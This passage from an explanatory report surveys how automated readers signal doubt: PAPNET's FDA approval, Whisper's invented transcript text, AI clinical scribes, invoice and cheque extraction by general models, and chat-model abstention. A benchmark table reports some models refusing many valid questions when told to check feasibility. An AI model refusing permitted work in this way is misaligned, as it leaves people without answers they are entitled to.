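The panel unanimously recommended approval, and the FDA granted it on 8 November 1995. The approval covered only one use. The FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) states that PAPNET was to "aid in the rescreening" of smears that a laboratory had already reported as negative. Laboratories also had to keep all their existing quality checks.

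This restriction greatly reduced what the company had to prove. Suppose a laboratory receives 400 abnormal smears and its technicians miss 120 of them. If PAPNET then finds half of those 120, the number missed drops to 60. Even finding a tenth of them would help patients, since PAPNET cannot undo a technician's detection. If PAPNET instead read the slides first and found half of the abnormal ones, it would miss 200, which is 80 more than the technicians. It would probably find more than half, because the smears people miss are harder than ordinary abnormal ones, but the company would have to show that it missed no more than people did.

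The FDA applied this logic for years. In December 1997, neither PAPNET nor its competitor AutoPap had approval for the first reading, according to CDC's *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*. Neuromedical Systems later told investors that it had begun selling a version for first reading in Europe and Asia, but was still finishing the US clinical trials it needed to apply for that use there.

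Intended use also determined what the company could advertise. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports that in October 1996, after reviewing a study of more than 16,000 patients, the FDA allowed the company to claim that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times as many missed abnormal smears as people re-examining the same number of slides.

### Whether PAPNET was worth its price

After PAPNET was approved, it was still unclear whether laboratories should buy it. Timothy O'Leary of the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology and colleagues used it to recheck 5,478 smears that laboratories had called normal, all from women in the American military. *Automated Pap Smear Screening May Be Cost-Prohibitive* (1998), a summary of the study in the medical journal JAMA, reports that PAPNET found six more abnormal smears, or one for every 913 it checked. The researchers estimated that each abnormal smear cost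 $33,781 to find with PAPNET and $1,065 to find by hand. The journal's editor concluded that a prudent health system would not adopt the device widely.

Dividing $33,781 by 913 gives $37 a smear. The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems' Launching Papnet Analyzer Dec. 1* reported that the company had expected patients to pay $35, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how much people would find by rechecking the slides themselves, rather than about the price. If PAPNET found seven times as many abnormal smears as people rechecking slides did, O'Leary's figures would imply that a person could recheck a slide for less than 20 cents, which is hardly plausible. The studies may have used different definitions of an abnormal smear, and military women may have had more regular tests than other patients.

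Testing women again was a cheaper safeguard. OncoLink's *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears*, a comment on the study, points out that a Pap smear detects only about 80% of cases but that the disease usually develops slowly. If each test misses 20% of cases and the errors are independent, three yearly tests miss fewer than 1%. The errors are probably not fully independent, but repeat tests still catch missed cases, roughly as deposit totals catch misread cheques. O'Leary and colleagues suggested other ways to reduce deaths from cervical cancer, such as testing women who were not having smears.

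PAPNET's American approval ended in 2009, when another company, BD Diagnostics, held it. FDA's public record lists the withdrawal without a reason.

### Could testing ever be enough?

PAPNET left the decision to a person. It was harder to judge whether a neural network could safely make such decisions itself, and people who studied the question disagreed about what would count as proof. Safety engineers present such proof in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

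Fischer believed that engineers could calculate how often a neural network would fail without warning. Suppose an engine must not exceed 4,500 revolutions per minute, and the network predicts 4,000 with error bars reaching 4,300. If the true speed is 4,600, the engine is over its limit and the error bars give no warning. Fischer proposed calculating the probability of such a failure for each possible input, weighting it by how often that input occurs, and adding up the results. An engineer could then compare the total with the levels in a draft international standard. The lowest level allowed a safety function to fail between one time in ten and one in a hundred, and the highest between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The banks' 1% error limit would have been at the strictest end of the lowest level.

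Fischer considered such a figure better founded than the estimates engineers made for conventional software, but had not yet tried the calculation on an industrial system. The calculation relies on accurate error bars and an accurate estimate of the data density, and Questar's error bars had already proved unreliable on new data. Direct testing avoids that problem, but showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure.

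A few years later, Kurd and Kelly argued in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for a neural network, and that industry therefore restricted networks to advisory roles. They cited the work at Aston as an example of the problem. Error bars and validation may help with uncertain outputs, they wrote, but the network remains a black box. British military standards required a safety case to include both test results and an analysis of the software. Engineers usually began that analysis by listing the ways the system could cause harm, then showed how the design prevented each one. They could not do this for a network whose behaviour depended on thousands of weights with no individual meaning.

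Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria. The network must have learned the right function, or a safe part of it. Its behaviour must be predictable and repeatable, so that further training does not destroy what it has learned. It must tolerate faulty inputs, and it must not produce dangerous outputs. Developers might meet these criteria by building the network from smaller parts whose jobs people can understand, or by stopping it from learning after installation. Both measures could make the network less capable, and Kurd and Kelly did not demonstrate a network that met all four criteria.

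Their objection to relying on tests alone is strong where a single rare failure could kill someone, because a good average gives little information about that failure. It is weaker for Questar or PAPNET, where a doctor or technician reviewed the results. The criterion on dangerous outputs is easier to meet than the others, since an engineer can enforce it without understanding the network. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can keep an engine's ignition timing within safe limits, whatever the network outputs.

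## General speech models in the clinic: transcription that invents words

Engineers can put fixed limits on ignition timing, but not on a sentence in a medical record. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. These programs first turn speech into text. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a well-known general model for doing this.

Whisper can write any text, whereas AT&T's telephone recogniser recognised only five command words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet, because they wanted one model that would work in most settings without extra training for each (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). It takes in 30 seconds of sound at a time and writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another. It gives every token in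 a vocabulary of tens of thousands a probability at each position, based on the sound and the text it has already written.

The earlier text helps the model when the sound is unclear. After "blood", the word "pressure" is likely even if a cough covers half of it. But the earlier text can also lead the model to write words nobody said. Once it has written "Thank you for", "watching" is a likely next word even if the room is silent. Researchers call fluent text with no basis in the recording a hallucination.

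OpenAI's engineers knew Whisper could invent words. Early versions guessed speakers' names because many training transcripts included them, and the engineers stopped this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names. They still listed "complete hallucination" among the remaining errors.

### The confidence signals Whisper provides

Whisper gives a probability for each token it writes and a probability that the segment contains no speech. Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability alone could not reliably identify silence. Their program therefore treats a segment as silent only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average logarithm of the token probabilities is below −1. An average of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37%. An invented sentence can easily score above this threshold because each word follows naturally from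 the last. It then stays in the transcript even if the no-speech probability is 90%.

A low average also makes the program try the segment again, choosing tokens more randomly, as does very repetitive text, which is a sign that the model is stuck in a loop. Whisper's standard procedure is therefore to retry an uncertain case, whereas Chow's machine sent such cases to a person.

Developers can still build a reject option from these signals. *Pisets* (2026) describes a transcription system for lectures and interviews that scores each word from its token probabilities and marks words below a threshold as uncertain. This should work better for mumbled words than for invented ones, which may get high scores because they fit the text before them.

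It is unclear how many AI scribes show doctors confidence scores. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists dozens of questions for hospitals to ask about a product, on topics from background noise to storage costs, but none is about confidence scores. Scores would also be harder to use in a scribe than in a plain transcriber, because a separate language model turns the transcript into a note, and a sentence in that note may draw on twenty words of the transcript or on none.

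### What Whisper added to recorded interviews

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of Whisper's invented text. It used 13,140 short recordings, nearly 40 hours in all, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, searched for extra text that differed between the two runs, and checked the results by hand. They found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, since the method misses anything Whisper invented identically both times.

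One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got most of this right, then added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl. The researchers judged 38% of the transcriptions with invented text to be harmful. Some included violence, names, family relationships or illnesses that nobody had mentioned. Others included thanks to viewers for watching, presumably because online videos often end that way.

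Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of people without it. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were the cause, since 41% of the audio from people with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the rest. In their statistical model, a difference of that size raises the odds of invented text by a little over a quarter, so pauses seem to explain only part of the gap.

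By December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. In the spring it had done so in 83% of runs on them, so the improvement was far too large to be chance. The researchers attributed it to an update to Whisper. They also found no comparable inventions when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would have missed any recordings on which only a rival failed.

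The problem is not limited to OpenAI's Whisper. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other recognisers wrote text for between 25% and 36% of files that contained only noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40% for one version of Whisper on audio without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 87% for the same version on a different test set. They found that the network's internal activity distinguishes these cases, and that adjusting it cut the rate to 27% with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Consultations are mostly speech, so none of these figures is an error rate for a clinic, but they show that a recogniser can be excellent on speech and still lack a way to reject non-speech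 that is as dependable as the cheque reader's rubbish class.

Buyers could easily overlook this because suppliers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If Whisper had added ten words to 1.4% of Koenecke's recordings, which averaged about 14 words each, its word error rate would have risen by only one percentage point.

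### Errors in the finished notes

Doctors at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe for two months in the summer of 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 31 volunteers used it for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of the drafts. The doctors rated each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it:

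| Type of error | Share of drafts | Share with a serious error of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented something | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Wrongly included or misattributed something said | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Showed bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two thirds of the graded drafts had no errors, and 5.3% had at least one serious error. One draft, for a patient with ankle pain, included an instruction to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. If the graded drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, and newer products may well do better.

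Other studies report much lower rates of invention, but they count different things. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 commentary, gives a range of 1 to 3% and notes that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions. The rate also depends on the unit counted. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a camera-equipped scribe that got 46 of 2,160 items wrong in simulated interviews about patients' medicines. That is only 2% of items, but a note contains many items. One error recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

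Defenders of AI scribes reasonably ask for a comparison with notes written by people, which are also imperfect. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that omissions are common in intensive care records. According to *For the record*, a review published in September 2026, assessors often prefer AI notes, which score well for organisation and thoroughness, and in some studies AI letters scored higher than letters written by hand. But a well-organised note can still contain an invented diagnosis. A fair test would have doctors and AI scribes write up the same recorded visits, then check both sets of notes against the recordings. The Davis study did not do this, so it cannot show whether the scribe made the records better or worse.

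The strongest argument for scribes is that they save time. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking free up more face to face care* (2026) says they save up to two or three minutes per consultation. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a cardiology clinic, reports about 30% less time spent on documentation and more eye contact with patients. A doctor with 25 consultations a day would save 50 minutes at two minutes per consultation.

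### Twenty products and two recordings

Ontario tested AI scribes before it approved any, but the test had little influence on which ones it chose. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every supplier the same two simulated consultations and had medical professionals assess the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the results for the 20 approved products. Nine invented information, such as a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

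These figures count products rather than notes, so they do not mean that 45% of notes contain inventions. However, the suppliers produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best version.

The products passed because accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159. Suppliers needed 371 points overall, with no minimum for accuracy, so one that scored zero for accuracy could lose another 139 points elsewhere and still win approval. Banks in the 1990s rejected a cheque reader that misread too much, whatever its other merits. Supply Ontario told the auditor that it considered its weights appropriate, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

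Supply Ontario also asked suppliers how they guarded against bias, such as bias against patients with strong accents, but did not ask for test results. It has since agreed to require them. NHS England tells each hospital to confirm that a product works with different accents, which is a large job. A hospital would need to check over 400 notes from each of two groups of patients to have a good chance of noticing that serious errors were twice as common in one group, at 10% instead of 5%. The Davis doctors graded 356 notes in total. In September 2026, *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* still listed accents among the subjects that need more research.

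Even less evidence comes from hospital wards, where several people may talk at once. The intensive care study, published in July 2026, is by its own account the first in that setting. It examined how well language models write up ward rounds and left the accuracy of the speech recogniser to later research.

### Deleting the recording

A bank that finds a misread cheque months later can correct the amount because it still has an image of the cheque. A hospital that finds an error in a clinical summary may no longer have the recording or transcript to check it against. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises that the hospital could delete both once a clinician has approved the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the product's safety and accuracy.

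Privacy is a good reason to delete the recordings. In 2024 an unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients at an Ontario hospital and sent the notes to current and former staff. But without the recording, nobody can establish whether the doctor said "no masses found" or the model invented it. An auditor can still spot an impossible dose or a contradiction, but can't tell from the note that the scribe left out a symptom.

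NHS England also tells hospitals to audit their notes regularly and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A hospital could do both by keeping a random sample of recordings, with suitable notice to patients, and deleting the rest. A thousand recordings would be enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

For long-term monitoring, Taylor and colleagues suggest a measure that takes less work, the share of each draft that doctors change. Like Chow's count of refusals, it doesn't require anyone to establish the right answers. But it is hard to interpret on its own, because a drop in edits could mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them closely.

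### The doctor as the fallback

The cheque reader sent operators the half of the cheques that were hardest for it to read. An AI scribe normally sends the doctor everything, without marking the doubtful parts. The doctor must therefore look for a few errors in a large amount of correct text, much like the tired labeller who had to confirm the address reader's suggestions.

In the cardiology clinic, which keeps its records in Dutch, the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". A wrong dose of the right drug is much easier to miss than an obvious error like this.

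The Davis study has the best figures here on how doctors edit their drafts, but editing is an ambiguous sign of how carefully they check them. Doctors left 15% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. In the median note they changed 9% of the words, but the averages for individual doctors ranged from 2% to 69%. Doctors who changed nothing may have checked the draft and found nothing to correct, since about two thirds of the graded drafts had no errors, while those who edited heavily may have rewritten the style and overlooked a wrong drug.

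The number of serious errors left in signed notes depends on the share that doctors catch, which the study did not measure. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch 90% of these errors, about one signed note in 190 would still have one. A doctor with 25 patients a day would sign such a note every seven or eight working days. If doctors caught only 50%, it would happen more than once every two days. Researchers could measure the real share by planting errors in drafts of simulated consultations, or by comparing signed notes with recordings.

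Sometimes the doctor cannot catch the error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports on simulated visits in which interpreters made 20 mistakes. One AI scribe copied 11 of them into its notes, and another copied 12. Of the 10 mistakes interpreters made in translating the patient's words, the scribes copied 8 and 10. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language would have heard the same mistake during the visit, so the note would look correct.

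Guidelines told Ontario's doctors to check every note, but the products did not have to make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to explore making this confirmation mandatory. This would record who approved each note, although a doctor could still confirm a note without reading it.

### What health authorities require

NHS England has the more detailed rules. A hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety case, keep a log of hazards and plan how it will monitor the product. Users must review every output before anyone acts on it. NHS England also publishes a register of suppliers, which had 19 entries when it opened in January 2026. The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete.

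In July 2026 Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published guidance titled *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that, under this guidance, a product is not a medical device if its maker intends it solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. NHS England updated its own guidance to match the same day, but it still says that summarising with generative AI would probably make a product a medical device, which could reasonably confuse a hospital that reads both documents.

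The decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who object that it relies on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) warned that regulators might treat similar products differently because of how their makers market them. The MHRA's approach resembles the FDA's treatment of PAPNET, whose maker needed less evidence because its intended use was narrow. But PAPNET only rechecked a technician's work, whereas an AI scribe writes the first draft and can introduce an error into a record that the doctor would otherwise have written correctly. The only safeguard is a review, and the Davis study did not measure how often it catches errors.

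## General models that read documents: what became of the confidence score

Speech recognition became a much bigger task when it moved from telephone menus to consultations, but the task of reading documents has often stayed the same. Companies still want the amount on a cheque or the due date on an invoice, and they can give the same page to either a dedicated reader or a general model.

These general models are vision-language models, which take in images and text and write text in reply. Given a picture of an invoice and a list of field names, the model writes a value beside each name, usually without special training on invoices. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of optical character recognition (OCR), finds that dedicated readers, general models, hybrids and commercial services are all in use. It proposes that all of them should meet the same standard,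 which is that a person can verify every element of the output from the image. Dedicated readers come close to this by design, unlike generative models.

### Why a generated value lacks a usable score

A dedicated cheque reader finds a region of the page and scores the possible readings of it, so its answer comes with a position and a score. A vision-language model encodes the whole page and, like Whisper, generates its answer one token at a time. It does not have to choose a region first, and where the ink is unclear, it can fill in plausible text using language patterns learned in training.

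That knowledge helps on clean, modern pages, but *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, warns that it may become a liability on badly damaged ones. It is also little help with strings that follow no pattern. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that models that accurately read meaningful words fail on meaningless ones. Account and invoice numbers are meaningless in this sense, and they are often what a business most needs to read correctly.

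Many models report a probability for each token, but the obvious ways of combining these into a score for a field work badly. Multiplying the probabilities penalises long values. An address of 20 tokens, each 98% likely, scores only 67%. Averaging them can hide a single doubtful digit. If a model is 60% sure of one token and almost certain of the other four, the usual (geometric) average is still 90%. AT&T's engineers had a similar problem with raw penalties and solved it by comparing rival readings of the whole cheque amount.

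Token probabilities also fail to reveal an error when the model strongly favours the wrong interpretation of a document. Suppose an invoice shows a subtotal of $1,000.00, tax of $80.00 and a total of $1,080.00, and the model gives $1,000.00 as the amount due. It has copied every digit correctly but from the wrong line, and if it strongly favoured that line, every token may have a probability close to one.

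*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested several confidence scores on fields that GPT-4o had extracted from real invoices; about 27% of the fields were wrong. The test measured how often a score ranks a correct field above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average token probability reached 0.71. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.69, and asking five times and counting matching answers gave 0.74. Calibration was also poor, with an average gap between score and accuracy of 25 percentage points for token probabilities and 16 for stated confidence.

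A small program trained on several statistics of the token probabilities did much better, at 0.88, so averaging the probabilities discards useful information. A program that used only evidence from separate OCR software, such as how clearly it could read the relevant part of the page, reached 0.90. Kumar concludes that measuring the page works best because the page causes most errors. With only 267 test fields, the difference between 0.88 and 0.90 could easily be due to chance.

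### General and narrow models on the same cheques

*Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on extracting the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 synthetic cheques. The table shows six of the systems. The scores for amounts and dates combine the share of returned values that were right with the share of true values the system found. A perfect score is 1.

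| System | All four fields right | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.4% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 41.7% | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Azure Content Understanding | 33.1% | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8% | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Small open model trained on cheques | 88.9% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| OCR with hand-written rules | 0.0% | 0.72 | 0.16 |

General models read the amounts well without any training on cheques, and easily beat the hand-written rules. Dates were much harder. Claude returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong or surplus ones, because it tended to report everything on the cheque that looked like a date. The AT&T reader also found several candidates on each cheque, but it gave at most one answer. The general models in this test are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

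The best result came from training a general model on about 3,000 cheques, which made it narrow again. Like early networks, a model narrowed this way can fail on cheques unlike those it was trained on. Patel and colleagues trained a slightly smaller model on the same cheques, then tested it on 400 Indian-style cheques from another source. It dated every one of them "06/05/2024". All its training cheques were from 2024. This is the same problem as the coffee stain, and a format check would not catch it because the date is in the right format.

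Dedicated readers seem to invent less text than general models. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) describes a dedicated reader that invented text in 7% of cases on its makers' own test, compared with 15% for Kimi-K2.6 and 22% for GPT-5.5. The makers chose the test images, so an independent test might show a smaller gap.

### Text that nobody can read

If a stamp covers the amount on an invoice, the right output is a refusal. Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Blind Compliance*, built a test that includes 200 images with text too degraded to read and 200 with the necessary text covered. Each came with a question that depended on the missing text. A further 200 questions of other kinds had proper answers, to show how often a model refused without good reason. The researchers asked everything twice, the second time with an instruction to check first whether the task was possible. Each cell gives the result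 without and then with that instruction:

| Model | Objected to degraded text | Objected to covered text | Refused a valid question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5% / 95.0% | 5.0% / 67.5% | 0% / 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0% / 98.0% | 12.5% / 83.0% | 0% / 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% / 41.0% | 15.5% / 39.5% | 17.0% / 79.5% |

Another model, GPT-4o, decided which replies counted as objections. It agreed with people about 86% of the time, so the figures are approximate.

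GPT-5 could evidently detect most of the unreadable text, but it rarely flagged it unless instructed to. If 10 forms in 1,000 have a covered field and these rates hold, GPT-5 with the instruction would catch about 7 of the 10 but also reject about 94 of the 990 good forms. By Chow's rule, that may still be worthwhile.

The instruction is a poor substitute for a threshold, though, because the effect of rewording a prompt is hard to predict. When Zhou and colleagues tried a milder instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far fewer valid questions (19.5%) and objected to more of the impossible ones across the whole test (81%, up from 62%). GPT-4o also refused fewer valid questions, but it objected to fewer of the impossible ones (61%, down from 81%).

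Developers can also train a model to leave gaps. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, rewarded a small model for copying legible characters and replacing unrecognisable ones with a space. On 400 blurred or partly covered cards, receipts and other documents, it averaged 58% on a measure of how closely its output matched the correct transcription, including the gaps. GPT-4o scored 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35%. The training hardly changed the small model's performance on ordinary documents. Some of its training receipts came from the same collection as the test receipts, which probably raised its score, but the result suggests that models guess partly because nobody has trained them to leave a blank.

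### Building a new score around the model

Most businesses cannot retrain the model they rent, so they add a confidence score from outside the model. In Microsoft's Azure service, specialised models read the text and produce confidence scores, while a generative model extracts the fields (Microsoft, 2025).

In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, used two general models that got only 52 to 64% of fields right. Their scoring program checks whether the print is legible and whether OCR software reads the same value in the same place. It compares the value's position with that of the same field on similar past documents. It also checks the format and the sums, and whether a second model gives the same value. It combines these results into one probability per field. The bank then uses labelled documents to set a threshold that keeps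 errors among the accepted fields below a chosen limit.

The table shows the share of fields each method could accept. The first column gives the better of the two models' stated confidence.

| Documents | Stated confidence, 10% error limit | New score, 10% limit | New score, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 1.6% | 49% | 28% |
| Synthetic invoices | 7.0% | 72% | 68% |
| Advertising orders | 2.9% | 71% | 41% |

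The reject option was almost useless with the models' own confidence but became useful with the new score. However, these error limits are loose. Under the banks' old 50/49/1 requirement, about 2% of accepted amounts were wrong. On real invoices, the new score accepts a similar share of fields, but up to 10% of those accepted are wrong. Jin and colleagues call even a single wrongly approved value a critical error. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the new system, which had to find up to 19 kinds of field, including full addresses in which one missing word counts as an error.

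Kumar reports a much better result from a similar combined score, with 99.1% accuracy after sending 20% of fields to people. This can't be right, because GPT-4o got only 73% of all the fields right. Even a perfect confidence score would leave at most 73 correct values among every 80 accepted, so accuracy could not exceed 92%. Elsewhere the paper gives 99.1% as the accuracy of its "top confidence band", which must contain fewer than 80% of the fields.

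### Sums and second readers

Checking that an invoice's figures add up is similar to balancing a deposit, and it catches many misread digits. It doesn't catch a wrong date or supplier. It is also less independent than the bank's check, because a general model writes every figure itself and could fill in a smudged total by adding the subtotal and the tax. The sum would then balance even if the printed total was different. OCBC's instructions to the models even state that the gross amount equals net plus tax. In OCBC's tests, checks of sums and formats added little, because most wrong values were well formed and the documents had no account numbers with check digits.

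Adding a second model helped more, raising the share of fields OCBC could accept on real invoices at the 10% limit from about 41% to 49%. When the models disagreed, the program chose the value with the higher score, which avoided some refusals.

Agreement is weaker evidence if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets 10% of fields wrong, and on 4% of fields both give the same wrong value. If their other errors fall on different fields, they agree on 88% of fields, and about 4.5% of those are wrong. A stricter agreement rule can't remove these errors. Repeated answers from one model are even weaker evidence, because Jin and colleagues found that it often returns the same wrong value every time. Kumar asks the same model in two ways, once for each field by name and once for whatever it can find on the page. This catches values the model invented to fill an empty field, but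 not a digit it always misreads.

A2iA's cheque reader compared two separate pieces of handwriting, but two models reading an invoice usually read the same ink. The old readers sent doubtful cases to a person. UiPath's documentation for its document software instead describes a procedure in which a generative model checks fields where a specialised model has low confidence. If the two models agree, the field can skip human review, even if one smudge has misled both.

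### Positions on the page and the review queue

A link from each value to its place on the page lets a reviewer check one spot instead of searching the whole document. Microsoft's Azure service has a setting that returns a position and a confidence score for each field. For models that give no position, *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) adds a small second model that looks for the place each value came from. It estimates separately how likely the value and the place are to be right, because either can be wrong without the other.

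After training, the second model correctly located 85% of fields on familiar kinds of document, but only 59% and 70% on two unfamiliar kinds of form. Its confidence scores were also much less reliable on those forms. Labelling about 120 fields from the new forms, in effect a tiny test deck, largely restored the reliability of the position score, whose ranking measure rose from 0.64 to 0.91 on one form and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the other. Somebody still has to notice that the forms have changed. A correct position also doesn't guarantee that the model chose the right field, since the subtotal in the earlier example really is printed where the link points.

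Finally, a person checks the doubtful fields. Because an invoice has many fields, the share of invoices that need no checking can be much smaller than the share of fields the program accepts. If an invoice has ten fields and the program accepts each with an independent probability of 50%, only about one invoice in 1,000 gets through without a person. In practice, the fields on a clear page tend to pass together, so the share would be higher, but much of the saving is likely to come from checking fewer fields per invoice. If ten accepted fields each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong.

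The queue also misses every error with a high score. Box, which sells document storage and extraction, tells customers that even a very high score is no guarantee and that they should check critical data regardless. For less critical fields, a company can check a random sample of what the program accepted. Jin and colleagues note that banks have to sample processed items anyway and can use the results to update the score. Buyers may also need to measure accuracy themselves before launch because, according to Microsoft's documentation, its custom neural and generative models provide no accuracy score during training.

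## Chat assistants and the option of not answering

OCBC could build a confidence score for invoices because it knew what each field should look like. A chat assistant has no such list of fields because people ask it about subjects as varied as drug doses, Latin phrases and tax bills. For each question, it must either answer or abstain, for example by replying that it does not know.

### Why Chow's rule does not fit an open question

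A digit reader assigns one probability to each of ten digits, so the best answer is easy to find and compare with Chow's threshold. A chat model assigns probabilities to tokens, and it can word the same answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" a probability of 40%, "It's Canberra" 35% and "The capital is Canberra" 20%. Together these give Canberra 95%, but no single reply reaches 50%.

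AT&T's cheque reader solved a small version of this problem by adding up every path that led to the same amount. Nobody can list every wording of a chat reply, so researchers approximate the sum by asking the model the same question several times, grouping the replies by meaning and measuring how widely the replies are spread across the groups. This measure is called semantic entropy. The method takes several times as much computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time still looks certain.

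Deciding what to withhold is even harder for long answers. If a biography contains 30 statements, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 40%. Withholding the whole biography would discard a lot of correct text, so the assistant should leave out only the doubtful statements. To do that, it needs a confidence score for every statement.

It is also unclear how much harm a chat assistant would do by answering wrongly or declining to answer, whereas a bank could work out the costs for its cheques. A novelist and a parent may ask the same question about a dangerous dose of paracetamol, and a wrong answer could be far more harmful for the parent. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.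 The harm from declining varies too. Banks paid clerks to read rejected cheques, but when an assistant declines a question, the person who asked usually has to look for the answer elsewhere.

### Calibration before and after further training

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies.

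OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning. It used multiple-choice questions, which avoid the problem of wording because the reply is a single letter. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

Kalai and colleagues, who reprint the chart, explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration. Pretraining penalises a model for inaccurate probabilities, so if scaling some of them up or down would improve its score, training is incomplete. When training instead rewards correct answers, the model gets the most reward by always giving the most likely answer. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for that answer towards 100%, even if the answer is right only 60% of the time.

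Newer measurements show the same pattern. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to answer factual questions accurately and found that this often weakened the models' own confidence signals. Encouragingly, a small separate program that estimated correctness from the network's internal activity still distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, once refitted. Much of the information seems to survive inside the network even when the output probabilities no longer show it. However, businesses that rent a closed model usually cannot see its internal activity.

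### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July (or 7 March, if it ignored the requested order of day and month), 15 June and 1 January.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its explanation with pretraining. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays don't, so it has to learn them one by one. The paper proves that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear, just as a statistician can estimate the number of unseen species in a forest from the number seen only once.

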